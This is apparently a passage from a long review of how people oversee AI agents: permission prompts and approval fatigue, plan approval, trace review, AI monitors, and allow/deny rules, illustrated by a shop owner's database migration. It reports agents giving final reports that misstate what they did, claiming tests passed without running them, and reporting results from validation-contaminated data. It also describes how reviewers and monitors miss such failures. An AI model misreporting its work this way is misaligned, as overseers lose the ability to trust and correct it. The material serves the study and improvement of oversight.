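| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

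With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions to the reviewer lets 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when the reviewer sees everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people. The model shows that more review can be worse if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but an owner can't use it to work out how many prompts a day are too many. The high failure rates also reflect a deliberately difficult set of examples, in which 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous. Far fewer would be dangerous in ordinary work, so the best share of actions to escalate is probably much lower than 64%. Turan adds that an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer.

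The model's least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, testers early in a session blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. If that were the reviewer's best performance in the model, at least 83% of the dangerous actions would get through at any threshold, because the guard can only let an action run or pass it to the reviewer.

### Better requests as well as fewer

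Cutting the number of prompts therefore can't solve the whole problem. Even if it had kept the testers as alert as they were at the start of the session, they would still have missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. They approved or refused 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the assistant was supposed to do, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these seven and only about 6% of the actions the task required, so they were telling the two apart. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

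The two experiments differed in too many ways to show that amateurs are better reviewers than professionals. In Yan's experiment, nearly two requests in five were out of bounds, so participants often found something to refuse, while Anthropic's testers each met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The actions in Yan's study were also milder, and some participants may have wanted them. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. But the plain descriptions probably helped, since they included the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

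Another group of 44 people in the same study saw only 10 prompts, because an automated reviewer had already approved eight of the required actions. They still saw all seven out-of-bounds actions and blocked 53.9% of them, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. This suggests that removing harmless requests won't by itself make people better at judging the rest. Cutting hundreds of prompts might still help, since 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

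Several researchers would rather change what the person sees. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each prompt should show whether and how the user can undo the action. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, so the user can inspect the changed files instead of predicting what a command will do. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still awaiting the user's decision. This works well for files, but not for sent emails.

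*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes changes to the reviewer's job instead. Organizations could rotate people between tasks, split long periods of oversight into shifts, and choose reviewers who understand the work and don't benefit from approving it. Software could also flag approvals that look careless. Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one person has approved a long run of submissions. These proposals are sensible, but neither paper tests them.

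The owner of a small shop has nobody to rotate with, so the agent's requests have to improve. Before it deletes anything, the agent could write, "I am about to delete 312 customer records as duplicates. In 47 cases, the name differs from the one on the record I would keep." It could then list a few of the pairs. An owner who saw a husband and wife paired as duplicates would know what to answer without reading any database code.

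## Approving a plan before work starts

With plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps before it changes anything, and the owner edits, accepts or rejects them. The owner makes one decision about the whole job instead of dozens about single commands, and can change direction before any work is wasted. If the shop's owner reviewed only single commands, the agent would already have decided what counts as a duplicate by the time it asked to delete 312 records. The drawback of plan approval is that the agent writes the plan before it knows everything it will find.

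*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who revise plans with an agent and suggest solutions before it starts work, to help it avoid problems they expect.

Whether reading a plan saves time depends mostly on how long the job takes. Suppose one plan in ten would lead to a wrong result, and the owner spots half of those. Reading the plan then prevents a failed run 5% of the time. If a run takes an hour, that saves three minutes on average, which justifies a two-minute read, but if a run takes two minutes, it saves only six seconds. Short jobs therefore rarely need a plan, unless a mistake would do harm that a second run can't repair.

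### From draft to execution

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that browses websites, runs code and handles files. A lead agent called the Orchestrator deals with the user and gives the work to other agents. A task proceeds as follows:

1. The Orchestrator decides whether the request is clear, and asks a question if it isn't.
2. It drafts a plan, which is a list of steps. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The Orchestrator can search the web or consult saved plans while drafting.
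3. The user edits the steps directly, comments on them, asks for a new plan or accepts. The Orchestrator keeps revising until the user accepts.
4. The agents carry out the steps, and the Orchestrator repeatedly assesses their progress. If it decides that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve that too.

Reviewing the plan lets users add information the agent lacks. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to look on Amazon. A user who believes that only Microsoft's website sells the official charger can change that step in a few seconds. The agent would have had no reason to ask about this, because the request was clear.

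Returning to planning in step 4 can also protect the user. In one security test, a fake "Chrome update" window appeared in the middle of a task. The agent recognized the trick, wrote a new plan and waited for approval.

But an agent can depart from the plan without the Orchestrator noticing. Each agent may take several actions within one step, and if something goes wrong it can change its approach without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues also often found agents doing more in a step than its description implied. Short plans leave plenty of room for this, and the median plan had only two steps on three of the four benchmarks they used.

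Longer plans would leave the agent less to decide on its own, but they take longer to read. Mozannar and colleagues suggest plans with several layers of detail, or plans that mark the steps where the agent needs feedback. They chose plain-language steps because users can easily understand and edit them. A plan written as a computer program could be more flexible, but most users couldn't check it.

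Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Seven often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed part of the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success, and three complained that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes. Five found the plans wordy or thought that single steps combined too many ideas. One participant, who was new to the system, admitted to being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't clearly understand how it worked.

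It's harder to say how much feedback on the plan improved the results. In a separate test on 162 research questions, another AI model played the user, with notes on how a person had solved each one. The success rate was 30.3% without this simulated user and 51.9% with it. But besides giving feedback on the plan, the simulated user helped when the agent got stuck, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks.

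### Changing the plan as results come in

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cocoa* that planning and execution should not be rigidly separated, because people often need to change a plan after seeing the first results. Their system puts an agent inside a document editor for scientific researchers. The user highlights a question in the document, picks one of several proposed plans and edits it like any other bulleted list. A switch beside each step assigns it to the agent or the user.

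The user can run the plan continuously or one step at a time. In continuous mode, the agent pauses only when it reaches a step assigned to the user. In stepwise mode, the user inspects each result before the agent continues. For example, someone running a literature search might remove irrelevant papers from the agent's list and add a few it missed, and the later steps would use the corrected list.

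Both features would help with the shop's duplicates. The owner could assign themselves the decision about which records to merge, and leave the agent to find the candidates and do the merging. This would put the check-in where it's needed, but only if the owner realizes that "remove duplicates" involves a decision. Stepwise mode requires less foresight, because the owner would see the merged records, and might notice that somebody's husband was missing, before the agent switched the website over.

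In Cocoa, the plan can also change after the user has accepted it. If the user edits one step and later steps no longer make sense, the system replaces them. For example, a step that searches for papers similar to a given set has to be replaced if the previous step now produces a list of authors. This is convenient when the steps only find and summarize papers and the user can see the new steps in the document. An agent that deletes records should ask for approval before running replacement steps.

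Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat assistant that used the same underlying agent. The 16 researchers who tried both found Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued being able to split the steps between themselves and the agent. The chat assistant had no editable plan, so the study doesn't show whether changing a plan along the way is better than approving it once at the start. Feng and colleagues mention a system where users approve the plan first as another strong comparison.

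### What counts as a departure

An agent with an approved plan should ask again when it departs from the plan in a way the owner would care about. Whether the owner would care is hard to judge from the plan's wording, as a few cases from the shop show.

| What the agent does | Does it fit the plan's wording? | Should it ask again? |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the records in two batches because one was too large | Yes | No |
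| Sets up the new database before exporting the old records | No | No, since nothing depends on the order |
| Uses an outside website to convert the exported file | Yes | Yes, since customer data leaves the shop |
| Treats everyone with the same email address as one customer | Yes | Yes, since people may lose their records |
| Emails the customers before switching the website over | No | Yes, since the announcement would be untrue |

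A strict rule would count anything the plan doesn't mention as a departure. A six-line plan includes almost none of the commands the agent will run, so the owner would be back to approving them one by one. Under a loose rule, the agent could do anything that serves the purpose of the current step. It would then be allowed to delete the record of one spouse in a married couple, because it believes it is removing a duplicate.

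In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator asks for approval when it decides the task needs a new plan. That works fairly well when the agent is stuck, for instance because a product is out of stock. But the shop's agent isn't stuck. Its rule runs without errors, so the Orchestrator would see a step proceeding as planned.

A more useful test is whether another reasonable reading of the same line would produce a different result. "Remove duplicates" could mean merging records that share an email address, which would delete 312 records, or merging only those that share both an email address and a name, which would delete 265. The agent can count both before it changes anything. In the 47 cases where the names differ, some may be one person who married or used a nickname, so neither rule is obviously right, and the agent should show the owner those cases.

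This test fails if the agent never thinks of the second reading, and the agent that chose a bad rule may be the least likely to question it. A separate monitor might do better. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can spot consequential choices an agent made without raising them with the user. It also tests whether monitors can find the evidence the user would need to check those choices.

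The owner can also make departures from the plan easier to detect by adding expected results to it. If the line read "Remove duplicates (about 30 expected)", a simple program could stop the agent at 312 without needing any rules about marriage. The agent could also look through the records, without changing them, before it drafts the plan, and list the 47 mismatched names in it. This preparation takes longer, but the owner would approve a plan based on the shop's actual customers.

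Too many new requests would bring back approval fatigue. Three of Magentic-UI's twelve participants thought it was excessive to ask for a change to the plan and then have to approve the changed plan. The agent could skip that approval when it has changed only what the user asked for. If it has changed anything else, it should point out the difference, which would also help the three participants who wanted plan changes to be more visible.

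### Fewer problems, but no better at catching them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. They defined each strategy by how it divided control between the person and the agent and how actively it engaged the person in supervision.

Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to intervene once such an action was visible did not improve as much. Overall, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people faced than whether they corrected them.

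Approving a plan and stopping the agent during its work are separate ways to prevent harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes ten problematic actions in 100 tasks and its user stops three, leaving seven. If plan approval reduces the ten to six and the user still stops 30%, about four remain. Harm falls by almost half, but the user still misses 70% of the problems. A user who watches less closely after approving a good plan could easily lose part of the gain.

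Participants' accounts suggest why a plan doesn't help more at this stage. Whether they intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgment. An approved line such as "remove duplicates" may make this harder to tell, because the deletion looks like something the owner has already agreed to.

Chen and colleagues also found that no strategy was best on all of the participants' own ratings. Contexts differed most clearly in how much people trusted the agent, so a strategy that reassures people in one kind of task may not reassure them in another.

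### Trust in a plausible plan

In a larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether taking part in the planning helps people judge an agent's work. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers examined the effects of involving people at each stage.

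User involvement helped repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, which could improve the results. But it did not help people trust the outcome when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. He and colleagues think this was probably because the assistant's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong.

Plan approval has a serious weakness, because a language model can write a sensible-looking plan for almost anything. The shop's six-step outline would look equally good whatever rule the agent used to find duplicates. The owner can check that the steps are complete and in a sensible order, but this is little evidence of how well the agent will do each one.

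Involvement also took considerable mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plans worse. For example, an owner in a hurry might delete a step that looks redundant, such as making a second copy of the old records, and an agent that followed the edited plan would skip it. He and colleagues conclude that designers should fit the amount of involvement to the task and the user.

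The assistant was an early one and worked in a simulation, so current agents probably write better plans. Better plans would contain fewer errors, but the remaining errors wouldn't necessarily be easier to see.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes the gap as evidence that people scrutinize plans more closely. This may well be right, because a plan is written in ordinary language, users see it before they become absorbed in other work, and there is usually only one to review.

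The other possibility is that plans contain more to disagree about. Two competent developers might want the same feature built in different ways, and each would reject the other's plan. Few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder. If so, users might reject 39% of plans and still be no better at noticing a dangerous step in a plan than in a permission prompt.

Users who reject a plan as a matter of taste may stop a dangerous step by accident. But they would ask only for the changes they wanted, so the dangerous step could easily remain in the next draft.

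The 39% is also a share of plans, and one task can produce several. If every task ends with an accepted plan, there are about 0.64 rejections per task. If tasks with any rejections average two each, users reject a plan in only about 32% of tasks. Users may reject some plans just to make their request more specific after seeing a first draft.

The two readings overlap, because even a user who rejects a plan as a matter of taste has usually read at least part of it. The 39% is therefore decent evidence that plans hold people's attention better than prompts do, but much weaker evidence that people find the mistakes in a plan.

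An experiment could separate the two by planting the same flaw in plans and in permission prompts, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command in permission prompts. One group of users would see a plan with the line "delete the old database once the new one is running", although no backup exists. A second group would see the deletion command in a prompt, and a third would see a prompt that describes the deletion in the same words as the plan. If the first group caught the flaw much more often than the third, people would be judging better at the level of the plan. If the first and third groups did equally well and both beat the second, the plain wording would explain the difference.

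Anthropic could also ask a sample of users whether they rejected a plan because it was risky, because it was mistaken or because they preferred something else, then check whether the next draft fixed the problem. Independent reviewers could judge how many plans and how many prompts deserved rejection. Reading time would be weak evidence of how carefully users review, since a plan takes longer to read than a command even when skimmed.

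The existing evidence fits the preference reading somewhat better. Most people who edited plans in Magentic-UI were adding preferences, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted plausible plans that were wrong. Neither group was using Claude Code, though, and professional developers may be better at spotting flaws in a software plan than members of the public are at spotting them in a travel assistant's plan.

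### What a plan can settle

The owner can decide some things before the agent opens the customer table. These include what the work is for, which systems and records it covers, which steps must come before others, and what the agent must never do. In the shop, the owner could write:

- Every customer keeps their order history and store credit.
- Change the customer records only, and leave the orders alone.
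- Keep the old database until I have checked the new one, and send the email last.
- Don't upload customer data to any outside service.

The first line helps the married couple more than any comment on "remove duplicates" would. It describes a result, so the agent can test its own rule by checking whether any store credit disappears in a trial merge. Software can enforce parts of the other three lines by limiting the agent's access, so those parts don't depend on the agent interpreting the plan correctly.

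A plan can't account for facts that nobody has discovered yet. One Magentic-UI participant asked how much a family would save with an annual pass to the Seattle Aquarium, and the agent assumed that the participant didn't live in Washington State. Neither of them had reason to think about residency until the agent reached the price list. Users' idea of a correct result can also change while the agent is working, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that it often did.

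The owner can still decide in advance what the agent should do if it discovers a certain kind of fact. The instruction "If two records share an email address but not a name, keep both and list them for me" protects the couple even if the owner doesn't know whether the shop has any such customers. Magentic-UI's plans have no formal way to represent such a branch, although a user could write it into the details of a step. But an owner who has never thought about shared email addresses won't write that instruction. What happens to the couple's records then depends on whether the agent stops when it finds two names at one address.

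## Reviewing traces and finished work

If the agent doesn't stop when it finds two names at one email address, the owner can still catch the mistake by reviewing the work afterwards. The agent's trace, the record of its steps and stated reasons, may include hundreds of tool calls and their results. Most products also offer something shorter, such as a closing message, screenshots, links to web pages, test results or, for software, a diff (a list of the changed lines). Reading the whole trace could take longer than doing the job by hand, but anything shorter may leave out the step that went wrong.

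### What each kind of record leaves out

The final message is the easiest part of an agent's record to read, but it covers the least of the agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, while the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about 9% of the agent's actions.

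A short message has to leave things out, so this isn't a fault in itself. It's more worrying that the messages, which usually matched the work when the agent followed its plan, became less faithful when it didn't. The order of actions in the message then tended to look more like the plan, so an owner who compares the message with the approved plan may find that the two match even though the agent did something else. This result concerns broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file, so it doesn't show how often the messages were wrong about details.

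Agents made some claims without verifying them. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action.

The full trace, by contrast, shows the person too much. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 web tasks. The tasks averaged 12 steps, and a person needed only about three of them to verify the answer. The others were mostly page loading, failed clicks and abandoned searches. A link to the source is shorter, but it may open the page without the agent's filters and sort order, so the person has to rebuild the search.

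People can also skip the trace and look at the finished work. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% compared the agent's code with the requirements, 56% read the diff and 38% relied on automated tests. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents write. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* felt they had to review everything again after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else.

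A diff also can't show what the agent should have changed but didn't. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real software problems. Hidden tests showed that 101 were defective, and the most common defect was an omission, such as a missing check.

AI reviewers also miss bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), review agents opened the defective file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. On one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the written description both stated the code's intended behavior.

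### Three studies of one agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype whose users approve a plan before the agent starts. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI's standard trace lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, alongside screenshots, and ends with a final answer.

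In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Even with a person checking, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium pass. In the faulty pizza order, which included side dishes, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer.

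Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Some saw a problem but did nothing about it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants looked at a finished task and decided whether the answer was correct. They could click on parts of the display to see screenshots with the relevant details highlighted, and could still open the full trace.

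| Display | What it shows | Accuracy when the answer was wrong | Accuracy overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text explaining the answer, with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

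The flowchart did worst, probably because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carries one of them out badly. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. With the specification, people lost track of how the agent had reached its answer and went back to the full trace more often, which may be why that display took longest. Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences.

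For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the matching part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

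| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the participant caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people had rejected when using the standard trace. People found errors faster with the new interface but didn't find more errors.

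The change in confidence may matter more. With the standard trace, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. People accepted wrong answers only 11 times with each, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. They made the display by hand but based it on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark.

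Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different display. Their system picks out the web pages the agent relied on, reopens them with the same filters and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people used it for four tasks and an ordinary list of links for another four, with the step-by-step trace available in both cases. When they reached the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with the new system and 168 with the links. Accuracy was 82.1% with the new system and 75.0% with the links, a difference that could easily be chance. Confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the new system and 4.82 with the links. Some of this extra confidence may have been justified, but some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted the answer.

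### What separated those who caught the flaw

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when nothing looks wrong. The researchers gave each of 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent that wrote the first version. Two of the six programs were correct, two failed an automatic check, and two had a flaw that the check didn't detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

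They fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the flawed program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up what each club member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

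Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each of the 71 flawed programs:

- In 65 cases, they did some checking beyond the automatic check.
- In 40, they checked something specific to the task's requirements.
- In 35, their check produced evidence of the flaw.
- In 30, they recognized what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the flaw. They fixed two others without going through all these steps.

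Few participants skipped checking altogether. Most failures happened because people ran a general check that couldn't have exposed the flaw, such as asking the agent to look over its code. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them and still missed it.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents didn't help. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but fixing a flaw takes time, so this doesn't show that spending longer helps people find flaws.

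Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. They fixed 28% of silent flaws before seeing the results and 51% afterwards. They did extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better aimed. A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

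Two of the tasks resembled the shop's problem. In both, the agent kept whichever duplicate record came first in the list when it should have compared the records' dates. Participants fixed nine of these 23 programs. They could check the code against a written brief that gave the correct rule, but the shop's owner has never written down what counts as a duplicate and would have nothing to check it against.

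### Finding choices that nobody mentioned

A monitor, meaning an AI model that reads another agent's work, could look for such choices on the owner's behalf. AgentMonBench, the benchmark from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tests how well monitors do this in software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete a few requirements from a project's documentation but leave the code unchanged. The monitor has to find behavior in the code that the documentation no longer covers. For example, the code may contain a rule for scoring unanswered questions that could reverse a ranking of AI models.
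- In SilentSwap, the researchers change five documented behaviors in the code in ways that existing tests don't detect. For example, a program that should accept only exact matches might now accept any answer with a similar meaning.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real session up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done. It has to identify the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm. In one example, the agent's cleanup could delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

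The researchers tested eight models, first with the original material and then with a tool that groups related evidence and links the groups together. A group might contain a request, the agent's action and its response. The table shows how well the models identified the missing requirement, the changed behavior or the decision, as scored from 0 to 1 by two other AI models.

| Part | Range with the original material | Range with organized evidence |
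|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

Organizing the evidence usually helped, but even the best model was far from reliable on real sessions. More detail probably wouldn't have solved this. The researchers examined three models' FeedbackTrace failures and found that the relevant events were always in the material the model had received. The models failed to recognize why those events mattered, much like the programmers who misread their own test results. Models released since then may do better.

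Monitors also raise false alarms. In a separate test with 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't, GPT-5.6 Luna with organized evidence flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. If one session in ten contained such a decision, GPT-5.6 Luna would raise about 85 alarms in 100 sessions, nine of them justified. GLM-5.3 would raise about 20, five of them justified, and would miss the other five decisions. An owner would soon learn to ignore GPT-5.6 Luna's alarms and couldn't safely rely on GLM-5.3.

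The researchers also connected the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks, each once with the tool and once without. In one task, Codex had to choose the best settings for a classifier, but the plan didn't define "best". Without the tool, it chose settings that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but made the classifier find only a third of the target cases instead of all of them. Codex mentioned only in its final response that it had assumed "best" meant most accurate. With the tool, it asked the user before choosing. In another task, Codex without the tool reported an improvement from a candidate trained partly on altered copies of the validation data. With the tool, it disclosed the problem and rejected the candidate. The researchers picked these tasks because they contained such problems and ran each only once per condition, so the results illustrate the idea but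 don't show how often it works.

### Reporting choices instead of steps

All of this suggests that the agent should report the choices and assumptions that affected the result, with evidence for each, instead of narrating its work. The owner could then skip the hundreds of routine steps and still see that the agent had treated two people who shared an email address as one customer.

The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is a serious objection, because its interface already listed assumptions and linked them to evidence, and people still missed just as many errors. The idea clearly doesn't work in every form, but the interface combined two kinds of information that probably affect people differently. Readers can compare an assumption with what they know, whereas a checked requirement is the agent's assessment of itself and gives them a reason to stop looking.

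Participants in that study often couldn't tell whether an assumption was right, because they were judging answers to other people's questions. A family knows whether an agent is right to assume that they live outside Washington State, but a volunteer in a laboratory doesn't. Several participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday work than in the study. This is a reason to keep testing the idea, but nobody has yet shown that a list of assumptions helps people catch more errors in their own tasks.

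The experiment with the Python tasks also suggests that the evidence must be able to prove the agent wrong. A screenshot of the finished database would look the same whether or not the agent had removed the right people, but a comparison of total store credit before and after the move would look different if the agent had removed the wrong ones.

In the shop, an ordinary closing message might read, "I moved the customer records to the new database, removed 312 duplicates and prepared the announcement. All checks passed." Every word could be true. A report of choices, with invented figures, might look like this:

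| Choice or open point | Evidence | Question for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| I treated records with the same email address as one customer. | I removed 312 records. In 47 cases, the names differ (list attached). | Are these 47 pairs one customer or two? |
| I didn't transfer store credit from the records I removed. | Total credit was $18,260 in the old database and is $17,120 in the new one. | Should the missing $1,140 go to the remaining records? |
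| I haven't tested whether customers can log in. | The trace contains no login test. | Should I test this before switching the website over? |
| I haven't sent the announcement. | The draft and the list of 4,892 recipients are attached. | May I send it once you have answered the other questions? |

An ordinary program can calculate the totals in the second row. Even if neither the agent nor a monitor had thought about shared addresses, the missing $1,140 would give the owner a reason to look at the records the agent removed.

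The third row lists something the agent didn't do, which an account of its steps would naturally leave out. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted more information of this kind, including what the agent had looked for but not found.

The report also has to stay short. An agent makes many small choices, and a list of 60 would be as hard to read as the trace. The agent could start with the choices that affect the most customers or money and leave out those that don't change the result.

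Wording the last column as questions could help with misplaced confidence. The owner would have to answer "Are Maria and Tom Keller one customer?" but could skip past "Duplicates removed" with a green check mark beside it. Zhang et al. and Grunde-McLaughlin et al. both suggest trying designs that make people think before they accept a result, but neither group tested one.

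## Rules and classifiers that decide what reaches the human

A report at the end of the job comes too late to stop an email to customers, and an owner who gets a prompt for every command soon stops reading them. Many agent products therefore use a filter that lets some actions run, blocks others and sends the rest to the owner for approval. The filter can be a list of rules written in advance or a classifier, which here means an AI model that judges each action as it comes up.

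### Deny, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common order for applying fixed rules. The software checks an action first against the deny rules, which always take precedence, and then against the allow rules, which let low-risk actions through without a prompt. Anything that matches neither goes to a human, so an action nobody anticipated reaches a person by default. OpenAI's network policy for its own coding agents similarly allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

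Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Applied to the shop, the sorting might look like this:

| | Little damage if wrong | Serious damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Rename a column in the new database: allow | Switch the website to the new database: ask |
| Can't be undone | Send a test email to the owner: allow | Email every customer: ask. Delete the old database: deny |

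An action can move between rows during a job. For example, the owner can reverse the deletion of 312 customer records while the old database exists, but not once it is gone. A fixed rule about the delete command would treat both cases alike.

When a rule calls for a human, the software has to stop the agent without losing its work. LangGraph, a library for building agents, does this with a function called `interrupt`. *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide from LangChain, the company behind the library, describes an add-on that checks each tool call against a policy the developer sets. If the call needs review, `interrupt` halts the agent and saves its state. The pause can last indefinitely, so the owner can answer the next morning. If several branches stop at once, LangChain gives each request its own identifier to match it with the right answer.

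Developers still have to decide when an agent should pause for a person. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints, which stop the agent at a set step however well the work is going, from escalation, which happens only under some condition, such as contradictory inputs. Escalation suits agents whose reliability is uneven, where nobody can predict which steps will need a person.

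Some frameworks write the condition as a formula. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has the agent escalate if its confidence is low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a budget. Any one of these is enough. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) arrives at what amounts to a simple version of Horvitz's upper threshold, for a person who always answers correctly. If the agent is right with probability p, and an error costs R times as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever:

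p < 1 − 1/R

If the owner needs 3 minutes to answer a question, and a faulty announcement does as much harm as losing 50 hours, R is 1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%.

An agent that is 99.95% sure would send the announcement under this formula, while Roitman's rule would stop it. Roitman's rule is cruder, but it doesn't rely on the agent's confidence when a mistake would be permanent. Neither rule protects the married couple, because the agent is confident about the duplicates and the deletion is low-stakes and, for now, reversible.

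### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

Users of coding agents often write allow rules that match the text of a command. If a user approves only `python merge.py january.csv`, the agent has to ask again for `february.csv` and every later file. After several such requests, the user may well approve every command that starts with `python`. But Python can run any program, including one the agent just wrote, so the new rule also covers a script that deletes the database or emails every customer.

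According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through a language such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had removed almost all limits; otherwise, about a quarter of active users had.

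OpenAI found the same habit among people using Codex inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`. People who work at an AI company presumably know what Python can do, so better warnings probably wouldn't solve the problem.

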